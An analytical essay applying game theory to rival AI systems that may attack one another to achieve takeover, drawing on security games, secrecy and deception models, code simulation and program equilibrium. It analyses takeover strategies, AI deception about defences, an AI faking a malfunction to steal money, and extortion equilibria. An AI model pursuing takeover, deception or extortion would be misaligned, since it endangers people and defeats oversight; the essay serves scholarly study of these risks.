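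The reason is probably similar to the laggard's reason for randomising. A rival cannot be certain that a state has armed heavily, because if it were certain and made concessions accordingly, the state could secretly save the money and still collect the concessions.

Making the investment visible can remove the danger. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) model a state that could arm and a rival that could attack to prevent it. If the rival can see the decision to arm, the threat of attack deters arming and there is peace. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of arming.

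### Two AI systems that can each attack or defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let both systems attack in a later version of their Lag-Attack-Defence model. The leader and the laggard each choose whether to attack, defend or pursue other goals, and neither sees the other's choice.

The lag matters more here than in the model with fixed roles. If both attack, the leader's attack lands first and the laggard loses. If the laggard attacks while the leader defends, the laggard's attack is ready after LT + AT and the leader's defence is ready after DT, so the laggard wins only if LT + AT < DT. With an attack time of 100 and a lag of 51, the leader's defence would have to take more than 151 to prepare.

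Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that these extra options change little. They expect a failed attack to leave the leader about as well off as a successful defence, so the leader has little reason to defend. The laggard is unlikely to attack unless it is very confident that the leader will not, because an attack would leave it undefended. Their argument about the leader would weaken if a failed attack brought heavy retaliation, because defending could then be the better choice.

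They then suppose that neither system knows which of them is ahead. A system might be certain that the gap is six months but only 50% confident that it is ahead. In the formula for a successful attack, the lag is then either plus six months or minus six months, each with probability 0.5.

This makes attacking less attractive, because an attack is less likely to succeed and the system is more likely to be attacked first, which makes defence more valuable. Additional rivals strengthen both effects, since an attacker has to defeat all of them to take over and any of them might attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about position favours defence, and they recommend increasing that uncertainty.

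To check this with other numbers, suppose a takeover is worth 10 to the system that achieves it, surviving behind a defence is worth 5, and losing is worth 0. The first system's attack beats a later system's defence with probability q = 0.3, and a later system's attack never beats the first system's defence. The table gives the expected utility of attacking and of defending when every rival attacks.

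| What the system believes about its position | Attack | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| It leads a single rival | 10 | 5 |
| It is equally likely to lead or trail a single rival | 5 | 4.25 |
| It is equally likely to be first, second or third of three | 3.33 | 4 |

As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say, uncertainty lowers the value of attacking far more than the value of defending. But this isn't enough to stop two systems from attacking each other. A system does better to defend when there are three.

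The result also depends on whether defences work. If q were 0.92 against every later system, attacking would be better than defending until there were fourteen systems. A system that might be behind and could not save itself by defending would have Schelling's reason to strike first. Uncertainty about who leads therefore seems likely to restrain AI systems only if a system that is behind has a reasonable chance of defending itself.

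### Whether secrecy prevents war or causes it

Recommending uncertainty seems to contradict a well-known theory of war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly and risky, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states still fight for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

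Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 1. If both think each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 5 − 1 = 4 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 4. But if one side has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 80%, it expects 8 − 1 = 7 from war. The other still expects 4, and no division of 10 can satisfy them both. The stronger side could say that it has a secret weapon, but a weaker side would say the same to get a better deal.

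Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that information prevents war only if the sides can make a bargain and keep it, and they assume that AI systems cannot. The leader would still gain by attacking after the laggard made a concession, so the laggard has no reason to concede anything. Without a possible bargain, the leader can use information about the balance of power only to judge whether it would win. Waiting does not reduce its temptation to attack if its chance of victory stays the same or grows over time.

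This is a fair reply. It amounts to saying that Fearon's commitment problem is severe enough to make his information problem irrelevant. The commitment problem can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. In the example, suppose a side has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance next year. War is then worth 4 to it today and nothing next year, so it will fight today unless its rival can credibly promise it at least 4 next year.

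Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep an agreement. In that case, more secrecy could do harm by hiding the information the two sides need to agree on terms. The recommendation of more secrecy is therefore safest where no agreement would hold anyway.

In contrast, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* recommends measuring AI capabilities better. It applies Fearon's model to a war between AI systems and people. The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. The paper also recommends capping improvements in capability, because rapid shifts in power make promises hard to believe. Its advice on measurement is compatible with the earlier recommendation for two AI systems only if people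 and AI systems can strike bargains that two AI systems cannot. That isn't obvious, since two AI systems might have ways to make binding commitments that people lack.

### Binding promises and conditional disclosure

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back that binds only one side does not help, because the other side then strikes. Conditional commitments can do better. In the symmetric example with a gain of 12, suppose B can bind itself to hold back if A does and to strike otherwise. A now gets 10 from holding back and 4 from striking, so it holds back, and B gets 10 instead of 4. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) credits Kalai and colleagues with proposing such commitments in 2010, including a version in which players can choose not to commit.

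The same idea could apply to private information. A system with a secret weapon may want to prove its strength to get a better settlement, but doing so might also show its rival how to defeat the weapon. It could safely disclose the secret if the rival had already committed to settle on terms that reflected the system's true strength, and not to use what it learned in an attack. The AI researchers Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied conditional disclosure between computer agents that can make such commitments. This would address both of Fearon's problems, since the commitment makes the settlement reliable and the disclosure removes the disagreement about who would win.

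Each side needs a way to check what the other has committed to do, which is difficult. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, DiGiovanni and Clifton's mechanism requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Revealing it could also be dangerous between systems that might attack each other, because the code may contain a flaw that the other system could exploit.

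## Airport patrols and attackers who may be watching

A defender often does not know whether its rival can see its defence plan. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in airport security, where the police have too few officers to guard everything and an attacker may watch them before choosing a target.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide which roads into the airport should have checkpoints. That November they began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. They had previously used each checkpoint on alternate days, so anyone who watched for a few days could learn the pattern.

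*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes ARMOR, a program that treats patrol scheduling as a Stackelberg game. The police commit to a probability for each possible arrangement of checkpoints or dogs, and the attacker observes these probabilities before picking the best target or choosing not to attack. ARMOR finds the probabilities that are best for the police given this response, and draws each schedule from them. Officers can override a schedule, but the program warns them if they force an arrangement that should be rare or forbid one that should be common.

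The police do not know who the attacker will be, so ARMOR includes several types of attacker, such as amateurs and well-financed terrorists, each with its own payoffs and probability. In the largest game, the police choose among 784 arrangements of dog patrols, and each type of attacker can attack one of seven terminals or not attack. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may still gain from the publicity even if the police catch them.

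Choosing the probabilities carefully can matter more than adding patrols. In a comparison for one Friday, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR gave the police a payoff of 1.37, while six units spread evenly at random gave −1.47. These payoffs are calculated from the model that ARMOR optimises, so they don't test whether real attackers watch and respond as the model assumes. The police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people bringing weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment.

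*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) questions the assumption that the attacker watches the patrols. Some evidence supports the assumption, including a terrorist manual that shows how much planning relies on public sources. But watching takes time and money, and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. If the attacker does not watch, the game is simultaneous, and the police may be using the wrong probabilities.

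### What commitment can add

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the two games call for different strategies.

| Payoffs (first player, second player) | Second plays c | Second plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **First plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If neither player sees the other's choice, the first player does better with a than with b whatever the second does. The second player's best reply to a is c, so the first player gets a payoff of 1.

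If the first player visibly commits to playing a and b with probability 0.5 each, the second player expects 0.5 from either reply. If the second player chooses d, the first player expects 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. The first player gains by sometimes using an action that is worse for it against either reply, because this changes the second player's reply.

The first player therefore does much worse if it guesses wrong about which game is being played. If it randomises but the second player isn't watching and plays c, it gets only 0.5. If it plays a when the second player is watching, it gets 1 instead of the 2.5 it could have had.

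### When one patrol suits both games

Security games have more structure than this example. In Korzhyk and colleagues' definition, the attacker picks one target and the defender assigns guards to targets. Guarding a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. The two sides may still value the targets differently.

Suppose, for example, that the police have one patrol for two terminals. An attacker gets 2 from hitting terminal A unguarded, 1 from hitting B unguarded, and 0 from hitting a guarded terminal. The police lose 1 if an attacker hits A unguarded, 3 if he hits B unguarded, and nothing if the terminal is guarded. (These numbers are invented.)

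If the attacker watches the patrols, the police should guard A two-thirds of the time. His expected payoff is then 2/3 at either terminal. Guarding A less would increase their average loss from an attack there, and guarding it more would lead him to attack B, where they would lose more. If he chooses A when the two terminals are equally good for him, the police lose 1/3 on average.

If the attacker does not watch, the police should still guard A two-thirds of the time, since any other probability would give him a single best target and the police would want to move their patrol there. But he now has to randomise too, attacking A three-quarters of the time. The police lose 0.75 on average, which is worse than when he watches.

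Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy against an attacker who is watching is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game whenever any part of a feasible patrol is itself a feasible patrol. Under this condition, for instance, a guard who can cover targets 1 and 2 together must also be able to cover either one alone.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that, in the simultaneous game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Zero-sum games are known to have this property. Security games share it because rescaling the attacker's probabilities target by target turns any security game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibrium strategies for the defender.

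The second step shows that a defender who commits visibly should also hold the attacker's best payoff to this minimum. If she left him more, she could guard all his favourite targets more heavily while keeping them slightly more attractive to him than the rest. He would still attack one of them, and she would do better whichever he chose, so her original strategy was not the best. This adjustment may require removing cover from one target but not from others on the same patrol, so the proof needs any part of a feasible patrol to be feasible too.

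The simultaneous game may have several equilibria, but in security games they are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker. The defender therefore cannot pick the wrong one. Equilibria are not interchangeable when two sides fear each other's first strike. If one side plays its part in the peaceful equilibrium and the other plays its part in the warlike one, the result is not an equilibrium and the peaceful side loses badly.

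The Los Angeles checkpoints meet the condition because each checkpoint covers one road. Iqbal and colleagues' 2025 model of tanks under drone attack seems to meet it too. The defender commits to a probability of protecting each tank, and the attacker sees these probabilities before choosing a target. Iqbal and colleagues derive exact formulas for the probabilities by making every tank equally attractive to the attacker. An equilibrium without observation would also require this, so the formulas should still hold if the attacker can't see the probabilities.

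### When the games call for different patrols

American air marshals have to fly complete tours, so they cannot guard just one flight of a pair. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard can cover either the first two of four targets or the last two.

| Target | Defender's payoff (guarded, unguarded) | Attacker's payoff (guarded, unguarded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
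| 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking. If the attacker is not watching, the guard might as well always cover targets 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

If the attacker is watching, the defender should cover the first pair only half the time. Both targets in it are then worth 3.5 to the attacker, and if he picks target 1, the defender gets 9.5. The defender gains by sending the guard to targets that nobody would attack for the other half, because this makes target 1 attractive enough for the attacker to choose. If the guard could cover target 2 alone, the defender would not need to do this. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether a marshal could leave one flight uncovered by travelling on it as an ordinary passenger. The marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe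 that commitment.

The theorem can also fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In another of their examples, the defender has one guard for three targets. An attack on target 1 gives her −10 if it is guarded and −11 if not, so guarding it barely reduces the harm. An attack on target 2 or 3 gives her 0 if it is guarded and −3 if not. The attacker gets 1 from target 1 if it is guarded and 3 if not, and gets 0 from each of the others if it is guarded and 2 if not.

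If the attacker can hit only one target, the defender should guard target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time, whether he is watching or not. If he can hit two and is watching, the same patrol is best. It makes all three targets equally attractive to him, and if he breaks ties in her favour, he hits targets 2 and 3 and her average payoff is −5. But if he can hit two and isn't watching, guarding target 1 cannot deter him. He hits it every time, she never guards it, and her payoff is −12.5.

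This case is relevant to a leader with several rivals, which might attack more than one of them at once. A defence that does little to limit the damage may be worth building, but only if the leader will see it and choose another victim. However, these models usually assume that the payoffs from separate targets add up. In *Additive Security Games*, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) use this assumption to classify the possible equilibria with several attacks into seven types. The assumption suits separate buildings better than rival AI systems, since a leader that disables three of its four rivals does not gain three-quarters of the benefit of a takeover.

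Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the two games require different strategies by generating 1,000 random games for each of many settings. Every game had 10 targets, with whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. The settings varied in the number of guards, the number of simultaneous attacks, and the size and number of possible patrols. For each game, they calculated the defender's best visible strategy and then checked whether any attacker strategy would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

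With one attack, the answer was always yes when each patrol covered a single target, as the theorem requires, and no in fewer than 6% of games when each patrol covered two or three. These exceptions disappeared as the number of possible patrols grew. This is reassuring for the air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the strategies differed in many games across a wide range of settings. These frequencies are only a rough guide, because random payoffs may not resemble those of real targets.

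### Not knowing whether the attacker is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who is unsure which game she is in. Chance first decides, with a known probability, whether the attacker can observe. The defender commits to her patrol probabilities without learning the result. The attacker then chooses a target, knowing those probabilities only if he can observe.

The game is a Stackelberg game if the attacker always observes the defender's strategy, and a simultaneous game if he never does. If he observes it only some of the time, her best strategy may differ from her best strategy in either game. But if her best strategy against an attacker who always observes is also a Nash strategy in the simultaneous game, it remains an equilibrium strategy however likely he is to be watching. This is because no other commitment would do better against an attacker who watches, and the strategy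 is also a best reply to one who does not.

The two games still differ in what the attacker has to know. An attacker who sees the patrol probabilities can work out his best target without knowing the defender's payoffs, but he needs to know them if he has to predict the probabilities himself. A defender who commits openly therefore relies less on the attacker knowing her payoffs.

### A laggard that reveals its odds

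In the running example, the laggard can do better than defend every time. Suppose it visibly commits to defending with probability *d*, and the leader sees this probability but not whether the laggard has defended on this occasion. Attacking is worth 10 − 7*d* to the leader and restraint is worth 4, so the leader has no reason to attack if *d* is at least 6/7. The laggard wants to use no more resources than it needs, so it chooses exactly 6/7 and gets

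6/7 × 8 + 1/7 × 10 = 58/7, or about 8.29.

This is more than the 8 it gets from a certain, visible defence, and more than the 7.37 it gets when the leader sees nothing. (These are again arithmetic on the example's invented numbers.)

The laggard also defends with probability 6/7 in the simultaneous game. As with the two terminals, only the attacker's behaviour changes. The leader attacks 26.3% of the time if it can't see this probability, and never if it can.

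The running example is almost a security game, if we treat restraint as a second target that the laggard "guards" by saving its resources. It doesn't quite meet the definition because guarding a target should always hurt the attacker, and restraint is worth 4 to the leader whatever the laggard does. The laggard's strategy is still the same in the simultaneous and sequential games. In the simultaneous game, the laggard has to defend with the probability that makes the leader indifferent between attack and restraint. When the leader can see the laggard's strategy before moving, that is also the lowest probability of defending that deters an attack.

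If the laggard defends with probability exactly 6/7, the leader does equally well by attacking or holding back. The laggard's payoff of 8.29 therefore depends on the standard assumption that the second player settles ties in the first mover's favour. If the leader attacked instead, the laggard would get only 4.8. The laggard can avoid this risk by defending with probability 0.87. Attacking is then worth 3.91 to the leader, which strictly prefers to hold back, and the laggard gets 8.26, only slightly less than before. These models make the assumption mainly because there would otherwise be no best commitment, since the laggard could improve on any probability above 6/7 by moving a little closer to 6/7.

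A laggard that does not know whether the leader can see its odds should still choose 6/7. If the leader sees them half the time, and otherwise attacks as often as in the simultaneous game, the laggard gets 7.83 and the probability of takeover is about 5.3%.

However, the leader must not learn the result of the random choice, because it would then attack whenever the laggard had no defence. The table compares what the leader might see.

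| What the leader sees | Laggard defends | Leader attacks | Takeover | Laggard's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 7.37 |
| The odds only | 85.7% | Never | 0 | 8.29 |
| The defence itself, and the laggard knows this | Always | Never | 0 | 8 |
| The odds and, in secret, the defence itself | 85.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 6.86 |

Alvim and colleagues classify their games by who moves first and by whether the attacker can see the defender's random choice. To show how much this visibility can matter, they describe a defender who holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce the bit or its opposite. An attacker who sees the coin knows which was announced and can work out the secret, but one who knows only that the coin is fair learns nothing about the secret from the announcement.

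The laggard must also be unable to abandon its announced odds. Once it has deterred the leader, it would get 10 by not defending and 8 by defending, so it would prefer not to defend. A leader that expects this will ignore the odds. At an airport, attackers can count patrols over several weeks and see whether the police keep to their probabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's laggard chooses only once, so there is no record to count. The leader would have to inspect the procedure that makes the random choice and be confident that the laggard will act on the result.

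### Choosing how much to spend

A defender may have to decide how much to invest as well as whether to defend. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, studies this choice with simultaneous moves. If the defender invests *t* in a component and the attacker invests *T*, the component survives with probability

*t*^*m* / (*t*^*m* + *T*^*m*),

where *m* measures how strongly the outcome favours the side that invests more. The attacker has an advantage if a system fails whenever any component fails, since the defender must protect them all. The defender has the same advantage if the attacker has to destroy every component, as it might with a laggard that kept many independent copies of itself.

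We can use Hausken's formula to check whether being seen changes the best investment. Suppose there is one component, *m* is 1, and each side pays 1 per unit invested. If the component is worth 100 to both sides, both invest 25, whether they choose simultaneously or the attacker sees the defender's investment first. But suppose it is worth 150 to the defender and still 100 to the attacker:

| | Defender invests | Attacker invests | Chance of survival | Defender's net payoff |
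|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's investment | 36 | 24 | 60% | 54 |
| The attacker sees the defender's investment | 56.25 | 18.75 | 75% | 56.25 |

A defender with more at stake than the attacker should invest more if it is visible, because this discourages the attacker. If the component were worth only 50 to the defender, it should invest less when visible (6.25 instead of 11.1), because the attacker would respond by spending less too. The equivalence for patrols therefore does not extend to contests of effort, except when the two sides are evenly matched. (The values are invented and the solutions are arithmetic on Hausken's formula.)

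### Whether to disclose a defence

The defender does slightly better in both unequal contests if the attacker can see its investment. In general, a defender that commits openly does at least as well as it would in secret, given the usual assumption about ties. It can always reveal the strategy it would have used in secret, and the attacker then has no better reply than before. The strategy revealed may be a set of probabilities, so the argument doesn't imply that the police should publish today's patrol positions.

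The argument also assumes that the attacker already knows everything else about the defender. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, report that earlier work modelled secrecy as simultaneous play and found disclosure at least as good as secrecy when the attacker had complete information. Secrecy or deception can be strictly better if the defender has private information, such as how well its defence works or how valuable the target is.

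A variation on the running example shows why. Suppose there are two kinds of laggard, equally common. An attack beats a strong laggard's defence 10% of the time and a weak laggard's 50%. If the leader cannot tell them apart, it expects to succeed against a defence 30% of the time, as before. Either kind can deter it by visibly committing to defend with probability 6/7, and gets 8.29. But if the leader knows that a laggard is weak, it expects at least 5 from attacking, so it attacks. The weak laggard then gets 4, so it wants to hide how good its defence is while letting the leader see how often it defends.

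A weak laggard may not be able to keep its weakness secret. A strong laggard that could prove its strength would have to defend only two-thirds of the time, and would get 8.67. If every strong laggard proved its strength, the leader would infer that any laggard offering no proof was weak. The weak laggard's secret is therefore safe only if strong laggards can't prove their strength, or would lose more than they gained by doing so.

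The defender might also lie. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) lets a first mover disclose correct, incorrect or no information about its defences. The model by Zhuang and colleagues extends this choice over several periods. In each period, the defender pays either for short-term protection, such as police patrols, or for capital defences that may keep some of their value in later periods. It then announces its choice truthfully or falsely, or says nothing. The attacker updates its beliefs about the defender and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, it learns more from the result.

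In Zhuang and colleagues' numerical examples, some defenders do best with secrecy or deception even when telling the truth costs less, because it lets them resemble defenders that interest the attacker less or distinguish themselves from those that interest it more. If the attacker can see at the start of each period what the defender really did in the previous one, deception helps the defender only once, because the attacker compares the announcement with the facts and recognises the type of defender. The model does not allow the defender to randomise. It is solved numerically for particular cases, so the results show that concealment can help a defender but not how often it would.

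## AI agents that can simulate each other

A defender can keep its plans secret or lie about them, because its rival can judge them only from announcements and outward signs. This may be harder for an AI system, because another system that has a copy of its code can run the copy on the situation the two are about to face and see what it does.

A laggard that ran a copy of the leader could learn of an attack before the leader had prepared anything. It would also know more than a laggard that only reasoned in a similar way to the leader. But running the copy takes computing power and perhaps a long analysis, so the laggard has to decide whether the answer is worth the effort. The leader may be unable to tell whether the laggard has run the copy.

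### Paying to learn the other's choice

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) starts from a game in which neither player sees the other's choice, and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action. This action reduces the simulator's payoff by an amount c, but lets it learn exactly what the other player will do and then play its best reply. The other player either cannot tell whether it has been simulated or cannot react to it.

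If the simulation cost c is very high, the simulator never simulates, and the game is the original simultaneous one. If c is negative, meaning that someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does. The simulated player then moves first, and the simulator is certain to see its commitment. At costs in between, the simulator chooses whether to simulate its rival, and the rival has to guess whether it is being simulated.

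The main example is about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that could use the money to make a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble could instead instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out what it will do.

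| Gains in thousands of dollars (Alice, Bobble) | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates, and trusts only if the AI will cooperate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice expects the AI to defect and walks out, so neither side gains anything. Adding that row creates an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly. Let *p* be the probability that the AI defects. Trusting blindly is worth 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − *p*) − 7. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, so 100*p* = 7 and the AI defects with probability 7/100.

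Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, Bobble gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. If she simulates with probability *s*, Bobble is indifferent when 150(1 − *s*) = 25, so *s* = 5/6.

Alice's expected gain is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating Bobble, still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

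Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information as the difference between what the simulator can expect with and without knowing the other player's action:

value of information = Σ P(action) × (best payoff against that action) − best expected payoff without knowing the action

In the trust game, knowing the AI's move in advance saves Alice $100,000 in the 7% of cases where the AI would defect, so the information is worth $7,000, exactly what it costs. Its value must equal its cost, c, whenever the simulator simulates only some of the time, because it would always simulate if the information were worth more than c and never if it were worth less.

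Alice does not simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper, because her probability of simulating, 5/6, depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include the cost. If simulation cost $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that the simulator's probabilities stay constant as the cost c changes, while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump.

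### Who gains from simulation

Simulation can help both players in the trust game because the only obstacle to cooperation is that Alice cannot trust Bobble. In a zero-sum game, it can only help the simulator. The fugitive at the bridges was playing a zero-sum game, since he died if the pursuer could see which bridge he was on.

Simulation can also help only the simulated player, as in what Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game:

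| Payoffs (simulator, simulated player) | Simulated player goes left | Simulated player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player does better by going left, whatever the simulator does. The simulator's best reply is to go down, which gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. But if the simulated player expects to be simulated, it goes right. The simulator's best reply is then to go up, which gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2. Being able to simulate can therefore leave the simulator worse off, even if simulation is optional and takes no resources.

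If simulating an opponent lowers the simulator's payoff by any amount, the option to simulate cannot remove an equilibrium in which both players' choices are certain, because the simulator would learn nothing. In the symmetric example of two sides that could strike first, mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, since each side is already sure its rival will strike.

In some games, simulation hurts both players. Suppose a founder invites a partner to join a startup. If the partner accepts, the business succeeds and each receives a payoff of 100. The partner then puts the money in an account with a four-letter password. The founder can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. If the guess is correct, the founder gets 200 and the partner gets −10. If it is wrong, the founder goes to jail, for a payoff of −999.

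Without simulation, the partner picks one of 26⁴ = 456,976 passwords at random. The founder's guess would almost certainly fail, so the founder leaves the account alone. The partner can safely accept, and both get 100.

But if the founder can simulate the partner, it can pay c to learn the password and then steal the money. The theft is worth 200 − c, which is more than 100 if c is below 100. The partner foresees the theft and turns down the offer, so the startup never happens. A promise not to simulate would not help, because the founder would want to break it once the money was in the account. Two AI systems that shared their code would run the same risk.

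### A laggard that can simulate the leader

In the running example, suppose the laggard can pay c to learn whether the leader will attack, early enough for a defence to work as well as one prepared in advance. (The solutions for the running example are again arithmetic on its invented numbers.)

If the leader attacks with probability *a*, the laggard's expected payoff with no defence is 10 − 10*a*. If the laggard simulates the leader, it defends only when an attack is coming, and its expected payoff is 5.6*a* + 10(1 − *a*) − c. The two payoffs are equal when *a* = c/5.6, so the leader attacks with that probability.

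The leader gets 3 from attacking a laggard that has simulated it, 10 from attacking one that has not, and 4 from restraint. It is therefore indifferent between attack and restraint if the laggard simulates it with probability 6/7, regardless of the value of c. With the remaining probability of 1/7, the laggard neither simulates nor defends.

This is the equilibrium as long as c is below 28/19, or about 1.47. Above that, the laggard does better by choosing without looking, so the game is simultaneous again.

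| Cost of simulating | Leader attacks | Laggard simulates | Takeover | Laggard's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 85.7% | 0.7% | 9.82 |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 85.7% | 3.6% | 9.11 |
| 1 | 17.9% | 85.7% | 7.1% | 8.21 |
| 1.4 | 25% | 85.7% | 10% | 7.50 |
| Above 1.47 | 26.3% | Never | 10.5% | 7.37 |

The laggard is better off at every cost at which it simulates, whereas the free detector that caught 80% of attacks left it worse off than no detector. The laggard never misses an attack when it simulates, and it knows when it has not simulated. It would also simulate more often if the leader attacked more. In effect, it chooses its own detection rate, and it chooses 6/7, the critical rate for the free detector.

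The leader could instead simulate the laggard. If this reduces the leader's utility by 0.5, it simulates 20% of the time and attacks only if it finds that the laggard isn't defending. The laggard defends about 92% of the time, and the probability of takeover is 1.7%. Simulation leaves the leader's utility at 4 and raises the laggard's from 7.37 to 8, so only the simulated player gains, as in the commitment game.

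### Learning the odds but not the draw

These results assume that the simulator predicts the exact action, including the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A program might use random numbers that the simulator cannot predict, so that a simulation reveals only the program's probabilities. Revealing them may not hurt the program, just as the fugitive at the bridges lost nothing by revealing his odds.

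This change is enough to prevent cooperation in a simple trust game. Alice can lend money to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 20, and if it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. She can pay 2 to simulate the robot, which reveals its probability of cooperating.

If Bob's robot always cooperates, he can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate to 5/6, where trusting the robot is worth 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0 to her. She then cannot recover the 2 she paid to simulate, so she would not have paid it, and the only outcome left is that she walks out.

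Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, so that she and Bob each gain 10 if it cooperates and she loses only 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, she would switch from full to partial trust, which Bob wants to avoid. At 88%, full trust is worth about 5.9 to her, more than the cost of simulating. In equilibrium, Bob mostly uses a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, but occasionally uses one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating, and both players make a profit.

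Simulation that reveals only probabilities also protects the simulated player's privacy. The partner in the startup could accept safely, because the founder would learn only that the password was random. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games this limited simulation allows new equilibria that are better for both players, while exact prediction does not.

In the running example, a laggard that can learn only the leader's probability of attacking never chooses to do so in equilibrium, however low the cost. The information would be worth the cost only if the leader sometimes used a program with a probability of attacking low enough for the laggard not to defend, and sometimes one with a higher probability. The leader would use the first program only if attacking gained it nothing on average, even though a laggard that simulated this program would not defend. Attacking with the second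 would be worse for the leader, because a laggard that simulated it would defend. The leader would therefore never use the second program, and the probability of takeover stays at 10.5%.

Letting the laggard read the odds without penalty could even make takeover more likely. If the laggard always read them, the leader could commit to attacking 26% of the time, just below the 5/19 (about 26.3%) at which the laggard would start to defend. The laggard would never defend, so every attack would succeed and the probability of takeover would be 26%. The leader's utility would rise from 4 to 5.56.

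### When both sides can read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004 for games in which players submit programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the first-strike example with a gain of 12, both sides strike if they cannot read each other's code. But suppose both submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. Both then hold back and get 10. If one side submits a different program, the other side strikes, and the side that switched gets at most 4.

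According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz showed that such programs can support any expected payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least its minimax value. A player's minimax value is the most it can get when the other player tries to minimise its payoff. In the running example, the minimax values are 4 for the leader and 5.6 for the laggard.

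One program equilibrium therefore has no attacks and no defence, with payoffs of 4 and 10. The laggard's program goes without a defence only if the leader's program never attacks.

Being able to read each other's code can support extortion as well as peace. In another equilibrium, the leader attacks an undefended laggard 44% of the time. The leader's program always attacks if the laggard submits any other program, so a laggard that defended would get 5.6, no more than it gets by staying undefended. The laggard's program defends if the leader submits any other program, so the leader cannot gain by attacking more often. Takeover is about four times as likely as in the simultaneous game.

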